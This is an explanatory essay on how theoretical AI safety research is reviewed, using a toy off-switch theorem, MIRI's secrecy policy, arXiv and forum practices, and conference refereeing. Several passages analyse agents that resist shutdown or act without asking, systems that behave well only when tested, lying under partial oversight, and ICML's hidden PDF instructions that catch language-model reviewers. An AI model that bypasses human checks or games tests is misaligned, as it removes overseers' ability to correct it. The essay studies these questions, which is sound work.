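# How theoretical AI safety research is checked, reviewed and corrected

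## What theoretical safety research claims, and how a claim can be wrong

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including harm from systems more capable and independent than today's. Most of their work is experimental. They train a model, attack it or examine its internals, and measure what happens. A smaller part is theoretical, meaning that its claims rest mainly on a proof, a formal model or an argument. Theoretical safety research is about advanced AI agents, which are systems that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. One branch, agent foundations, covers how idealised agents should reason and decide, and when they should trust themselves or the successors they build.

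To check a theoretical claim, somebody has to read it closely and look for a step that fails, because there is no experiment for another laboratory to rerun. Much of the work appears first as preprints, which are papers made public before or without peer review, or as posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish without referees and discuss one another's work in comments. Readers have found errors in some of this work, both in proofs and in the lessons people drew from sound proofs.

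### Theorems, formal models and conceptual arguments

A theorem derives a conclusion from stated assumptions. Suppose two programs play a game in which each can read the other's code, and each cooperates if that code is identical to its own. Then two copies of the same program will cooperate. Anyone who accepts the assumptions has to accept the conclusion.

A formal model represents a situation as quantities so that people can calculate with them. Suppose that an overseer reads a fraction of an agent's reports. The agent gains 1 point for a lie that the overseer doesn't read and loses 9 points for one that the overseer does. On average, the agent then gains by lying if the overseer reads fewer than one report in ten. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing what to include in the model is harder. A critic would ask what justifies the 9-point penalty and the assumption that the overseer recognises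 every lie it reads.

A conceptual argument is made in ordinary language. For example, a system that can tell when people are testing it could behave well in tests whatever it would do elsewhere, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour after release. A reader can doubt the premise that the system can tell, and can check whether the conclusion follows. The Alignment Journal, a new venue for this kind of research, accepts conceptual arguments only if they are "precise enough to be wrong".

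Many papers combine all of these, with a proof of a theorem about a formal model and an argument for why the model matters.

### One theorem about an off switch

AI safety researchers commonly worry that an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to resist shutdown. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a catalogue of research agendas, lists this as a core problem. The toy theorem below concerns an agent that might not resist. It uses a simplified form of the off-switch game, a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT has studied with colleagues.

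An agent can take one action, say placing a large order with a supplier. The action is worth some amount U to the human in charge. The agent does not know U but has probabilities for its possible values, and it wants to do whatever is best for the human on average. It has these options:

- act at once, which is worth the average of U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- wait, so that the human can look at the plan and press the off switch exactly when U is negative. Waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), that is, of U with every negative value replaced by 0.

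A hypothetical draft paper contains the theorem that an agent uncertain about U strictly prefers waiting to both alternatives. The proof is short. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. The same holds for the averages. Therefore the agent strictly prefers to wait.

The last step does not follow, because "at least as large" allows a tie. Take an agent that is uncertain, as the theorem requires, and gives equal odds to U being 1 and U being 5. The human would never press the switch, so waiting and acting at once are both worth 3, and the agent has no reason to wait. This is a counterexample, a case that meets the assumptions of a claim but violates its conclusion. It exposes a **proof error**, meaning that the stated conclusion does not follow from the stated assumptions. The theorem is easy to repair by adding the assumption that the agent gives some probability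 to U being negative and some to U being positive. Waiting then beats acting by the average loss that the human prevents, and it beats switching off by the average gain that the agent would otherwise give up.

The repaired proof is valid, but the theorem may still mislead because it assumes that the human never makes a mistake. Suppose the agent believes there is a 90% chance that U is 10 and a 10% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 8, and waiting for the human's decision is worth 9. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, in either direction, waiting is worth 9 − 10e, which is less than 8 when the human errs more than one time in ten. If the agent is 99% sure that U is 10, an error rate above one in a hundred is enough to make waiting worse. So a confident, well-meaning agent may do better, by its own calculation, to act without asking. If the paper says that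 the symbol for the human stands for real operators, it contains a **modelling error**, meaning that the mathematics is valid but its objects do not represent what the paper says they represent, so checking the algebra will not reveal the error.

The abstract may also contain the claim that advanced AI systems will let people switch them off, but the theorem does not prove this. It covers only an agent that already wants what is best for the human and has only those three options, so the agent cannot argue with the human or cut the wire to the switch. The claim in the abstract is an **overclaim**, in which the prose asserts more than the theorem or argument establishes. Other people can also introduce an overclaim years later, by citing a careful paper as support for the idea that uncertainty makes AI systems safe.

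Whether a flaw is a modelling error or an overclaim depends on what the authors wrote. Every model leaves things out, and a theorem about an infallible human is not mistaken if its authors present it that way. If they describe the idealisation in the body of the paper but omit it from the abstract, the abstract overclaims, and they can correct it by changing one sentence. If they believe the idealisation is accurate, they have made a modelling error and need a different model.

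Reviewers also judge whether a correct result is worth publishing. A referee (an expert whom an editor asks to assess a paper) might well reject the repaired theorem even though it is correct, because decision theorists have long known that free and reliable information never makes an ideal decision-maker worse off on average. The Alignment Journal's acceptance criteria separate whether a paper's claims are correct from whether it gives insight and whether it is the most valuable thing for at least some researchers to read now. A rejection therefore does not show that a reviewer found a mistake, and nobody can infer an error rate from a rejection rate.

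### Why checking is hard here

Theoretical claims can be hard to test by experiment because the systems they describe may not exist yet. If a researcher gave a present-day chatbot an off switch and the chatbot disabled it, this would not refute the toy theorem, because the theorem covers only agents that maximise the human's average benefit and the chatbot may not be one. If the chatbot left the switch alone, this would hardly confirm the theorem either, because training on examples of obedience could produce the same behaviour. An experiment can still test an assumption. For example, a researcher could measure how often people press the switch wrongly and compare the result with the threshold above. This would show whether the model fits those people and that switch, but not whether it fits a much more capable agent that has learned to influence them.

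This separates theory from the rest of the field, which uses a different kind of evidence. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified the papers accepted at ten large conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics from 2020 to 2025. Of the 2,182 that counted as safety research, 93.8% relied on automated metrics such as benchmark scores. There is no benchmark for a proof about idealised agents. Even when the systems exist, the theory can match them poorly. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a significant gap between typical training set-ups and the theoretical models of them.

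Another difficulty is that few people know both the mathematics and the reasons for doing it. A mathematician with no interest in AI safety could have caught the tie in the toy proof but missed the assumption that the human is infallible. A safety researcher might question that assumption but miss the tie. The founders of the Alignment Journal write that traditional journals often lack familiarity with the alignment literature and its motivating problems. They are arguing for their own venue and give no figures, but the difficulty is plausible because their list of topics runs from statistical physics and learning theory to metaethics, and few referees could cover more than a small part of that range.

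Researchers also keep changing their definitions, and a change can turn a wrong proof into a right one. The first version of the toy theorem was correct, even for ties, if "the agent accepts the off switch" means that waiting is never worse than the alternatives, but it was false if the phrase means that the agent strictly prefers to wait. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether a result holds only because they define a term differently.

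The boundaries of the field are also unsettled. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that defining AI safety as the set of projects that aim to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk. Counts of safety papers depend heavily on the definition used. When Silva compared labels with a broader classification of overlapping conferences, only 27.3% of the 1,882 papers classed as safety under the broader scheme were also in Silva's safety class.

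### Where the work appears and who produces it

Agent foundations papers are rare at the big conferences. Silva found 37 in six years, or 1.7% of safety papers. Their share fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 because the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282. The percentages work out to about six agent foundations papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025.

A language model assigned the labels from titles and abstracts alone, though a second model agreed with it on the broad research area for 85% of the safety and ethics papers compared. Each paper received one main topic, so a proof about how humans could supervise stronger systems would probably count under oversight, not agent foundations. The count of 37 papers therefore covers only one branch of theoretical safety research. The codebook included labels for formal theory and formal proof, but the published table of methods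 and evidence gives no figure for either.

The more serious gap is that the study excludes workshops, journals and preprints, where much of the theory appears. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) ran into the same problem when comparing safety research with AI ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to safety, so they assembled 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They added preprints because the newest safety work often comes out as preprints and blog posts.

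The evidence on the forums themselves is older. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) reported rapid growth in the field's output on the Alignment Forum and the preprint server arXiv from 2012 to 2022. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. Both results predate most of the growth that Silva measured, so they are better evidence of where the field's habits come from than of its current makeup. No public count covers all of the research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* leaves out privately shared documents and, by its own account, mostly captures work on problems that people already know how to write papers about.

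The groups that specialise in theory are tiny. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 4 staff at the Alignment Research Center and 2 at CORAL, an agent foundations group, compared with 40 people at Anthropic working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. These are one compiler's estimates, and they leave out academics and independent researchers who work on theory part of the time. They still suggest that an author has few colleagues to turn to.

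Those colleagues are also likely to know one another. *What holds AI safety together?* traced co-authorship across 200 safety papers and found that over 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. A long chain of co-authors is enough to connect two people, so they may not know each other, and the sample was not limited to theory. Still, an editor who wants a knowledgeable referee with no ties to the author has few people to choose from.

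### What sociologists have found

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, studies the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines four sites: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It concludes that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. The forums that circulate research also recruit and shape the people who will later judge it.

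If that is right, modelling errors should be harder to catch from inside the group than some other errors. A reader who shares the author's outlook can still notice a tie in an inequality, but is less likely to question an assumption that everyone in the group makes. This is an inference from the study, not one of its results. Ahmed and colleagues asked how the community develops and sustains itself, not how often its claims are false, and they deliberately left parallel communities such as AI ethics largely aside. Many academic specialities also train their own reviewers, so without a comparison group it is difficult to say how far the pattern is peculiar to AI safety.

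*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, reports similar evidence. It says that David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, collected the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding mainstream machine learning venues. They said that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to, that they lacked time, and that they didn't know how to write papers for those venues. The article is based on interviews and examples, and Transformer discloses that its main funder is also a major funder of AI safety.

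There has been one small attempt to measure how often alignment research is independently verified. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study in which a single coder examined ten alignment papers for signs of good evidential practice and found independent verification in none of them. The paper argues that independent verification therefore cannot be common, but its own interval for the rate extends to 27.8%, so the result is compatible with more than one paper in four having been verified. The sample also included experimental work on training and interpretability, where verification means repeating a measurement. Verifying a theorem means working through the proof, which a reader can do without leaving any trace in the paper.

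## Private drafts, preprints and public comments

A paper containing the off-switch theorem could go from first draft to citation without an editor handling it. The author might show the draft to a few colleagues, post a revised version on arXiv or a forum, and answer comments. If someone finds a mistake, the author decides whether to correct it and how prominently. Different people read the paper at each step, often without leaving a public record.

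### Drafts and workshops

Authors choose their first readers. A shared document suits this stage because a reader can attach a question to a specific line, and the author can fix that line before anyone else sees it. A colleague who tried a few numbers in the toy theorem would soon notice the tie. The author would add the missing assumption, and the public would never learn that the first version was wrong.

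Asking colleagues to comment on a private draft is probably the easiest way to remove errors, but it is hard to study because counts of published errors leave out mistakes caught in a draft. Often the only trace is a line in the acknowledgements thanking several people for their comments. Readers cannot tell from that line who checked the proof, who read only the introduction, or whether someone raised an objection that the author ignored, so they may give the paper too much credit if they treat each name as an endorsement.

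Close colleagues can start checking a proof immediately because they already know the definitions. Outsiders may not have time to learn the motivation for the theorem, but they are more likely to question assumptions that the author and close colleagues share.

Workshops bring in a few more people. ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of AI alignment, planned to gather more than 100 researchers for five days, with tracks on agent foundations, causal models of agents' incentives and the theory of how neural networks learn. Participants could also propose and lead sessions, so an author could present a half-finished proof to people from a related speciality. Listeners can ask about a missing step immediately, but they cannot check a long proof during a talk. Later readers will not know about the objections unless somebody writes them down.

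### Research that MIRI withheld

Some work stays private. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that developed many of the ideas in agent foundations, decided to keep most of its new results to itself. In MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), written with colleagues, Nate Soares explained that results would stay internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), reporters called the policy the most extreme reaction they had seen to worries about publishing potentially dangerous work.

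The policy allowed exceptions. One researcher agreed with MIRI that the researcher's own agenda should stay public. A commenter on the Alignment Forum understood the policy to require no bureaucracy when everyone on a project thought the work should obviously be public.

MIRI feared that a better theory of how to direct powerful AI systems might also help people build them. Soares compared this with probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to discovering methods that can. He favoured delaying release, possibly for a very long time, because it is very hard to predict which other ideas an insight will lead to. He also reported that researchers thought more freely in rooms and retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the conversation private. MIRI was also in a hurry, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time.

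MIRI acknowledged that under the policy it would lose scientific feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere. It expected to suffer this loss in full, but still predicted faster progress overall.

The same post shows how secrecy can prevent checking. Soares wrote that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks, roughly, how an agent can justify trusting successors that reason much as it does. He promised a paper soon, "Or, at least, eventually." Readers had no definitions, theorem or proof, so they could neither confirm the solution nor refute it. A published proof with a mistake would have been more useful in one respect, because somebody could have found the mistake and learned from it.

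Soares defended the delay with a comparison from physics. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations. Soares thought outsiders could wait for MIRI to distill its ideas, just as most scientists could skip Faraday's notes and wait for the equations. But by Soares's own account, Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday's work. The comparison therefore supports sparing most people the rough notes more strongly than it supports withholding them from the few outsiders who might want to read them.

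The claim that privacy helps researchers think is plausible, but the evidence for it is their own reports, which describe how freely ideas came, not how many were right. MIRI could test its ideas internally, since its new research involved writing software to try out intuitions and colleagues could criticise one another. But Soares conceded that, for the moment, people would have to judge the resulting understanding mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. The loss of outside critics matters more if demonstrations cannot expose bad ideas.

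He also wrote that he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood their motivation. He concluded that they had not been gaining much from his explanations. But he admitted that his academic papers did a poor job of saying what he had been confused about and how the result helped. An author can hardly discover this problem without outside readers, because close colleagues already know what the paper is for.

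An organisation that delays publication may also change direction before it explains its results. By 2024 MIRI had turned towards policy and outreach, and one commenter on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* wondered whether staff recruited for technical work could make the change. Such changes put unpublished theory at risk because the people who understand it may move on to other work.

### What arXiv moderators check

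An author who wants more readers and a citable version can post the paper on arXiv. Before each submission becomes public, a volunteer moderator with an advanced degree in the field checks that it is in the right subject category, has the form of a scholarly article and is likely to interest researchers. arXiv can also decline work that lacks originality or significance, or that contains plagiarised or falsified material.

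arXiv's moderators do not referee papers. A moderator may typically screen 10 papers a day in about 10 minutes, according to *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the role. If a submission looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts it. In a minute, a moderator can see that the off-switch paper has definitions, a theorem and references, but cannot work through the proof. Moderators also do not send comments to authors. One moderator wrote in *Moderating principles* (2022) that there is "essentially no quality control", because a preprint server exists to distribute papers openly, not to vet them.

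arXiv also controls who may submit. Until January 2026 a newcomer with an email address from a reputable research institution could usually post without further checks. Since 21 January, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, while people who have already posted in the same section are exempt. arXiv introduced the rule to reduce fraudulent submissions. It may discourage some newcomers to safety theory, particularly those who know nobody in the relevant section, but it does not add a reader who checks the proof.

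arXiv is better at preserving a paper's history. Once it has announced a paper, it considers an author's request for removal only if the submitter had no legal right to grant the licence. An author who finds an error can post a new version under the same identifier and describe the change in a comments field on the paper's page. Links to the earlier version still work, so anybody can compare the two and see that "strictly prefers to wait" has acquired a new assumption. Someone who downloaded the first version has to return to the page to find out.

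A critic can also respond on arXiv, usually by writing a full paper. arXiv accepts shorter "comments-on" papers too, which cite the identifier of the work they criticise. *Policies for specific content types* sets out the procedure. The original authors may post a reply. Each critic may submit only one comment on a given paper, so if the argument continues, both sides must post new versions of the existing comment and reply. This creates a stable, citable record of the dispute, but it takes some effort. arXiv does not normally accept very short work, so it might reject a two-line counterexample to the toy theorem, and the critic would probably just email the author.

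### arXiv's rules on position papers and machine-written text

arXiv has become stricter because people now use language models to produce papers in large numbers. On 31 October 2025 it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science category would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them and they had passed peer review. A review article surveys existing research, and a position paper argues for an opinion. Authors have to supply proof of peer review, and arXiv is likely to reject the paper if they don't.

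arXiv explained that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that language models had made them easy to write. In the announcement, which 404 Media quoted at length, arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of an old rule. It had never routinely taken such papers, but it had made exceptions for work of academic interest from known researchers.

This rule affects safety theory because much of it consists of conceptual arguments. A paper arguing that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour after release, with no theorem or experiment, could reasonably be classed by a moderator as a position paper and need proof of peer review. The off-switch paper, which contains a false theorem, would count as ordinary research and could be posted without that proof. A survey that compared ten theorems about off switches and pointed out errors in three of them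 would first have to be accepted by a journal or conference. The rule may well keep out a lot of poor writing, but it selects papers by type, which is little guide to whether they are right. arXiv does not normally accept proposals for future research either, so research agendas may have to be published on forums and organisations' own websites.

In May 2026 arXiv announced a penalty for authors who submit a language model's output without checking it. Research Information reported the terms, citing Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's computer science section. Offenders are banned for a year, and then must have papers accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting them on arXiv. The penalty requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check the output. Dietterich's examples included references to papers that do not exist and leftover chatbot remarks, such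 as an instruction to fill in a table with the real numbers. He argued that readers who find such evidence cannot trust anything else in the paper.

Dietterich made the announcement in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page, as Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, pointed out. arXiv's published policies support it. They make every author fully responsible for a paper's contents, whatever tools produced them, and list suspension of submission rights as a possible sanction. In July, Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, gave CERN Courier (2026) a somewhat milder account of the penalty. He said that authors can ask for reinstatement after the suspension, and that arXiv will require peer-reviewed submissions only "in a number of cases", typically lifting the restriction after three such submissions.

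arXiv finds offenders with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers. Sigurðsson said that such tools have a short useful life because language models keep changing and users adapt to arXiv's measures. Research integrity experts welcomed the penalty but warned that it might be impossible to enforce at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

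Even perfect enforcement would catch only careless authors, because an invented reference shows that nobody read the paper properly before submitting it. A language model can also write a tidy proof with real references and a false last step. The penalty doesn't apply to an author who reads that proof and misses the error.

### Comments and votes on the forums

A forum post can attract criticism within hours, and it appears right below the post. Only members can post and comment directly on the Alignment Forum, but its posts also appear on LessWrong, where anybody can open an account and reply. The potential readers of the off-switch theorem therefore include colleagues in agent foundations, programmers interested in decision theory and people who have never read a proof.

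Readers vote on posts and comments, and votes from users with a high standing on the site count for more. A post that gains votes quickly stays visible for longer and finds more readers, some of whom may be able to check it. The site can also put the highest-scoring comments first, which helps a new reader find a good objection in a long thread. This helps less when somebody points out an error a year later, because the new comment starts with no votes and most of the voters have gone.

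The LessWrong discussion of MIRI's secrecy policy is a small example of this system. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the announcement and received 12 comments from eight people, one of whom wrote four. The highest-scoring comment began by discussing focus and distraction on the internet. Commenters could debate MIRI's reasons for the policy, but they had no research to check. Because the comments are on LessWrong and the announcement is on MIRI's website, someone who finds the announcement first may never see them.

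The number of comments on a theoretical post is a poor measure of how closely it has been checked. A thread about the off-switch theorem could have 40 comments on whether a real AI system would cut the wire and none that test the inequality, while the only comment in another thread could give a counterexample. A lack of comments is even harder to interpret, because a reader who checks a proof and finds it correct has little reason to say so.

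Forums provide feedback quickly, and their readers choose what to review. Someone who reads a proof because the problem fascinates them may check it more carefully than a referee who accepted it as a duty. The founders of the Alignment Journal agree that such interest is a powerful source of useful reviews, and they plan to let researchers volunteer to review papers. They also argue that forum feedback is very uneven, and that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible because nobody assigns the few specialists to particular posts.

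The size of the audience could greatly affect whether an error is found. If each reader independently has a 2% chance of checking the crucial step and noticing that it fails, the chance that at least one of them finds the error is about 18% with 10 readers and about 98% with 200. Two posts of the same quality could therefore receive very different scrutiny because one had a better title and attracted more readers.

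The figure for the popular post is probably too optimistic, because readers are not independent. If they all share the author's assumptions, the two-hundredth reader will miss the same modelling error as the first. People may also check a post less carefully when it already has many votes, because they assume somebody else has checked it.

The journal's founders also point out that public discussion tends to make authors and critics more combative and less frank. The resulting thread can be hard to use, because it wanders and participants may settle a disagreement many comments after they began it. A critic who would tell an author in a private document that a definition makes no sense might say so more gently in public, or not at all. But a public thread preserves the objection, so later readers can judge whether the author answered it.

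### Correcting a post

If a commenter posts the counterexample to the toy theorem and the author accepts it, the author can reply in the thread, edit the post or publish a new one. Only people who read the comments will see a reply. Everyone who opens the post from then on will see an edit, but if the author changes the theorem without a note, the comment will seem to be about a mistake that isn't there. A new post may reach many of the original readers, but links from elsewhere will still lead to the old one.

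A careful author would therefore put a dated note at the top of the original post, identifying the false statement and linking to the corrected version. The note would help new readers, but not someone who read the post in its first week and repeated in their own paper the claim that uncertain agents accept off switches.

Repairing a proof can take much more work than adding one assumption, as it did when researchers found that a proof of the natural latents theorem was wrong. A counterexample may show only that a proof fails, leaving open whether the theorem can be proved another way. The author then has to tell readers that the status of the result is unknown, which is more awkward to write in a note than that the error has been fixed.

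### The LessWrong Review

Once a post leaves LessWrong's front page, people have little reason to read it critically again. The site tries to give them one with an annual Review, which selects the posts that have held up best. Posts become eligible at the end of the year after they were published, so posts from 2024 became eligible at the end of 2025. The wait is nearly two years for a January post and about one year for a December post.

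LessWrong users first nominate posts that they still consider valuable. Reviewers then write public assessments, which can cover how an argument has held up, what later work changed and whether they would still recommend the post. Finally, users vote, and the site features roughly the top fifty posts throughout the following year.

The written reviews are the part most likely to expose an error, and the delay helps reviewers find errors that were not apparent at first. When the off-switch theorem was new, a commenter could have found the tie in the proof but could not have known how people would use the result. Two years later, a reviewer might notice that several authors had cited it to support a stronger claim than it justifies, and could warn readers.

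LessWrong hopes the Review vote will reflect a post's lasting value better than votes cast when the post is new, but a post can have lasting value and still contain a false theorem. Readers might rank the off-switch post highly because it gave them a clear way to think about shutdown, even if its proof needed repair. The site has also shown prediction markets on whether individual posts will reach the top fifty. These markets may indicate a post's eventual reputation earlier, but a trader who expects voters to overlook an error has no reason to bet against the post.

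The Review also depends on people remembering posts and nominating them. A post that few people noticed when it appeared is unlikely to be nominated, and without a nomination the Review doesn't re-examine it. An error in an obscure post can therefore remain until somebody tries to build on the result.

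## Refereeing at conferences and academic journals

Unlike forum readers, who can choose whether to look at a proof, a referee takes on the whole paper and has to recommend whether to publish it. Machine learning researchers mostly send their work to conferences, which review thousands of papers on a single timetable. Philosophers and mathematicians mostly use journals, whose editors handle papers one at a time. Theoretical safety papers can go to either, but neither guarantees that anyone will check every step of a proof.

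### A proof at a machine learning conference

Suppose the off-switch paper gained two theorems with long proofs and was submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference along with ICML and ICLR. NeurIPS's 2026 rules limit the main text to nine pages but don't count appendices, so long proofs tend to go there. In its *PaperChecklist*, NeurIPS asks authors whether they have included complete proofs of all their results, and encourages them to add a short sketch if the full proof is in the supplement.

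NeurIPS gave reviewers about four weeks in 2026, from 29 May to 25 June. Many conference reviewers are authors themselves. ICML requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer with each paper they submit, and may reject all papers by a reviewer who neglects the job. ICML's 2026 instructions asked area chairs, who each supervise the review of a group of papers, to bid on the papers they wanted and to check that each paper had four qualified reviewers. All four may be well qualified in machine learning without any of them working on decision theory.

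Reviewers have some freedom over how much of an appendix to read. NeurIPS's 2026 guidance for theory papers makes correctness the primary criterion but tells reviewers that they "are not expected to verify every line". They should examine the core arguments closely enough to be highly confident in the results. A reviewer could do that for the original off-switch proof in a few minutes and would probably see the tie, but with forty pages of lemmas, the reviewer has to guess which ones are most likely to fail. ICML warns its reviewers that checking whether a paper supports its claims, which may involve verifying proofs, is often the most time-consuming part of the work.

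NeurIPS also asks reviewers to judge a theorem's assumptions partly by the norms of the existing literature, which can let a modelling error through. For example, if earlier papers on off switches all assumed that the human never makes mistakes, a reviewer has less reason to object when the next paper assumes it too.

Reviewers can be fairly confident about a paper without having carefully checked its mathematics. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the form that NeurIPS reviewers completed in 2021. A confidence score of 5 out of 5 meant that the reviewer had checked the mathematics and other details carefully. A score of 3 meant that the reviewer was "fairly confident" but had not checked them carefully. A theory paper could therefore be accepted without any reviewer having carefully checked its proof.

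Authors can answer the reviews before the decision. NeurIPS gave them a week to do so in 2021, and further discussion followed. In 2025 ICML let authors link to new proofs in their replies but did not require reviewers to follow the links, so an author who repaired a lemma at this stage could not be sure anyone would read the repair. ICML also began publishing the reviews of accepted papers that year, so readers can see whether a reviewer questioned a particular step. At NeurIPS the area chair recommends a decision, and more senior chairs help settle difficult cases.

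### Which work goes to which venue

Theorems about how trained systems learn fit the large machine learning conferences, and game theory fits general AI conferences. Work on idealised reasoning can go to logicians or philosophers. Even papers on a single topic, such as off switches, can suit different audiences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, published at the AAAI conference in 2025, shows that when a human and an agent each see only part of the situation, the agent may avoid shutdown even if it is helping a perfectly rational human. Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*, which proves theorems about when agents will try to influence the pressing of a shutdown button, appeared in the journal *Philosophical Studies*.

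Conferences offer fewer openings for purely conceptual arguments. NeurIPS first ran a track for position papers in 2025, and accepted 40 of the 496 that reached full consideration, about 8% (NeurIPS, 2025). Under arXiv's new rule on position papers, such decisions can also affect whether a paper appears on arXiv.

A journal editor chooses referees for each paper and can wait months for their reports. A referee at a mathematics journal therefore has more time for a long proof than a conference reviewer with several other papers to assess, although referees differ in how much of it they check. The editor can also send a revised version back to the same referees.

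Philosophy referees mostly assess arguments. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, explain correctly how it relates to the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. It need not persuade the referee, and Schwarz says that published papers rarely convince him. He also puts the acceptance rates of highly ranked philosophy journals below 5%.

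### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

NeurIPS has twice tested whether its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 the organisers randomly chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions and gave each to two separate committees. They repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference received 9,122 submissions. That year, authors knew that two committees were reviewing their paper and had to answer both sets of reviews, but the committees did not know about each other.

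| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by only one committee | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about half | 50.6% |

Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that review had not become noisier as the conference grew. Their sample of 882 papers includes 118 that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and these count as agreements. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

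Much of the disagreement came from taste. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) adjusted the 2014 scores for how harshly each reviewer marked and estimated that about half the remaining variation reflected opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). When the 2021 organisers asked chairs about papers on which committees had split, 48% of the responses described a borderline case with no real disagreement.

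The chairs described some splits in which one committee had found a significant problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. NeurIPS had planned to accept any paper that either committee recommended unless the other found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. It rejected four papers that one committee had recommended because the other had found such a flaw. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. These cases show that a committee can miss a serious problem, but not how often this happens, because nobody knows how many flaws both committees missed.

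Agreement between committees does not measure that rate either. As Cortes and Lawrence put it, "Consistency does not imply correctness." Suppose that 100 papers each contain a false theorem and that two committees review them independently. If each committee catches 10% of the errors, both will catch the error in about 1 paper and both will miss it in about 81, so they will agree on about 82. If each catches 90%, both will catch it in about 81 and both will miss it in about 1, which gives the same total. Agreement on 82 papers is therefore compatible with both very poor and very good checking. Committees could even agree perfectly without checking any proofs, for example if both accepted papers according to the number of references.

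To measure error detection, researchers need papers with known errors. *FLAWS* (2025), which introduces a test of whether language models can locate errors in papers, cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and still recommended acceptance.

### Review load and AI-written reviews

Conferences now need far more reviewers than they did in 2021. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. The conference accepted 5,355 papers.

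Some of those reviewers apparently had a language model write their reviews. Graham Neubig, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher who had submitted a paper, suspected that AI had produced some of the reviews he received and asked for help on social media. Pangram, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, examined about 75,800 ICLR reviews and classified 21% as fully AI-generated. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reported the figure from an article in *Nature*. The figure is one company's estimate of how many reviews AI wrote, and it doesn't measure whether the comments were right.

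During the dispute, ICLR (2025) explained that reviewers could use language models if they disclosed this and took responsibility for the result. The organisers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs when both flagged one as entirely machine-written. Chairs could then treat this as one sign of low quality, as they would a very short review. The organisers did not penalise reviewers automatically because they considered the detectors far from perfect and did not want to punish people who had used AI only to improve their wording.

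ICML enforced a stricter rule for some of its 2026 reviewers, who had agreed not to use language models at all. It let the others use them for limited purposes. The organisers hid instructions in each submitted PDF telling any language model that read it to include two randomly chosen phrases in the review. This caught 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models and who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers because their designated reviewers had broken the rule. The method catches only careless users, so the true number of violations was probably higher. The paper does not judge the quality of the reviews.

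An AI-written review may be as good at finding a false lemma as a hurried human one, and AAAI added AI-written reviews to the human ones for its 2026 conference. But if reviewers don't disclose that AI wrote their reports, an area chair who sees four reports may wrongly believe that four people have read the proof.

During ICLR's 2026 review, someone also exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the platform that runs the process, and released the names of authors, reviewers and chairs for more than ten thousand papers, which ICLR (2025) put at 45% of the conference. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organisers stopped the discussions, assigned new area chairs and restored every score to its value before authors had replied. If a reviewer had raised a score because the author repaired a proof, the increase was lost, and a new chair had to decide from the discussion whether the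 repair deserved credit.

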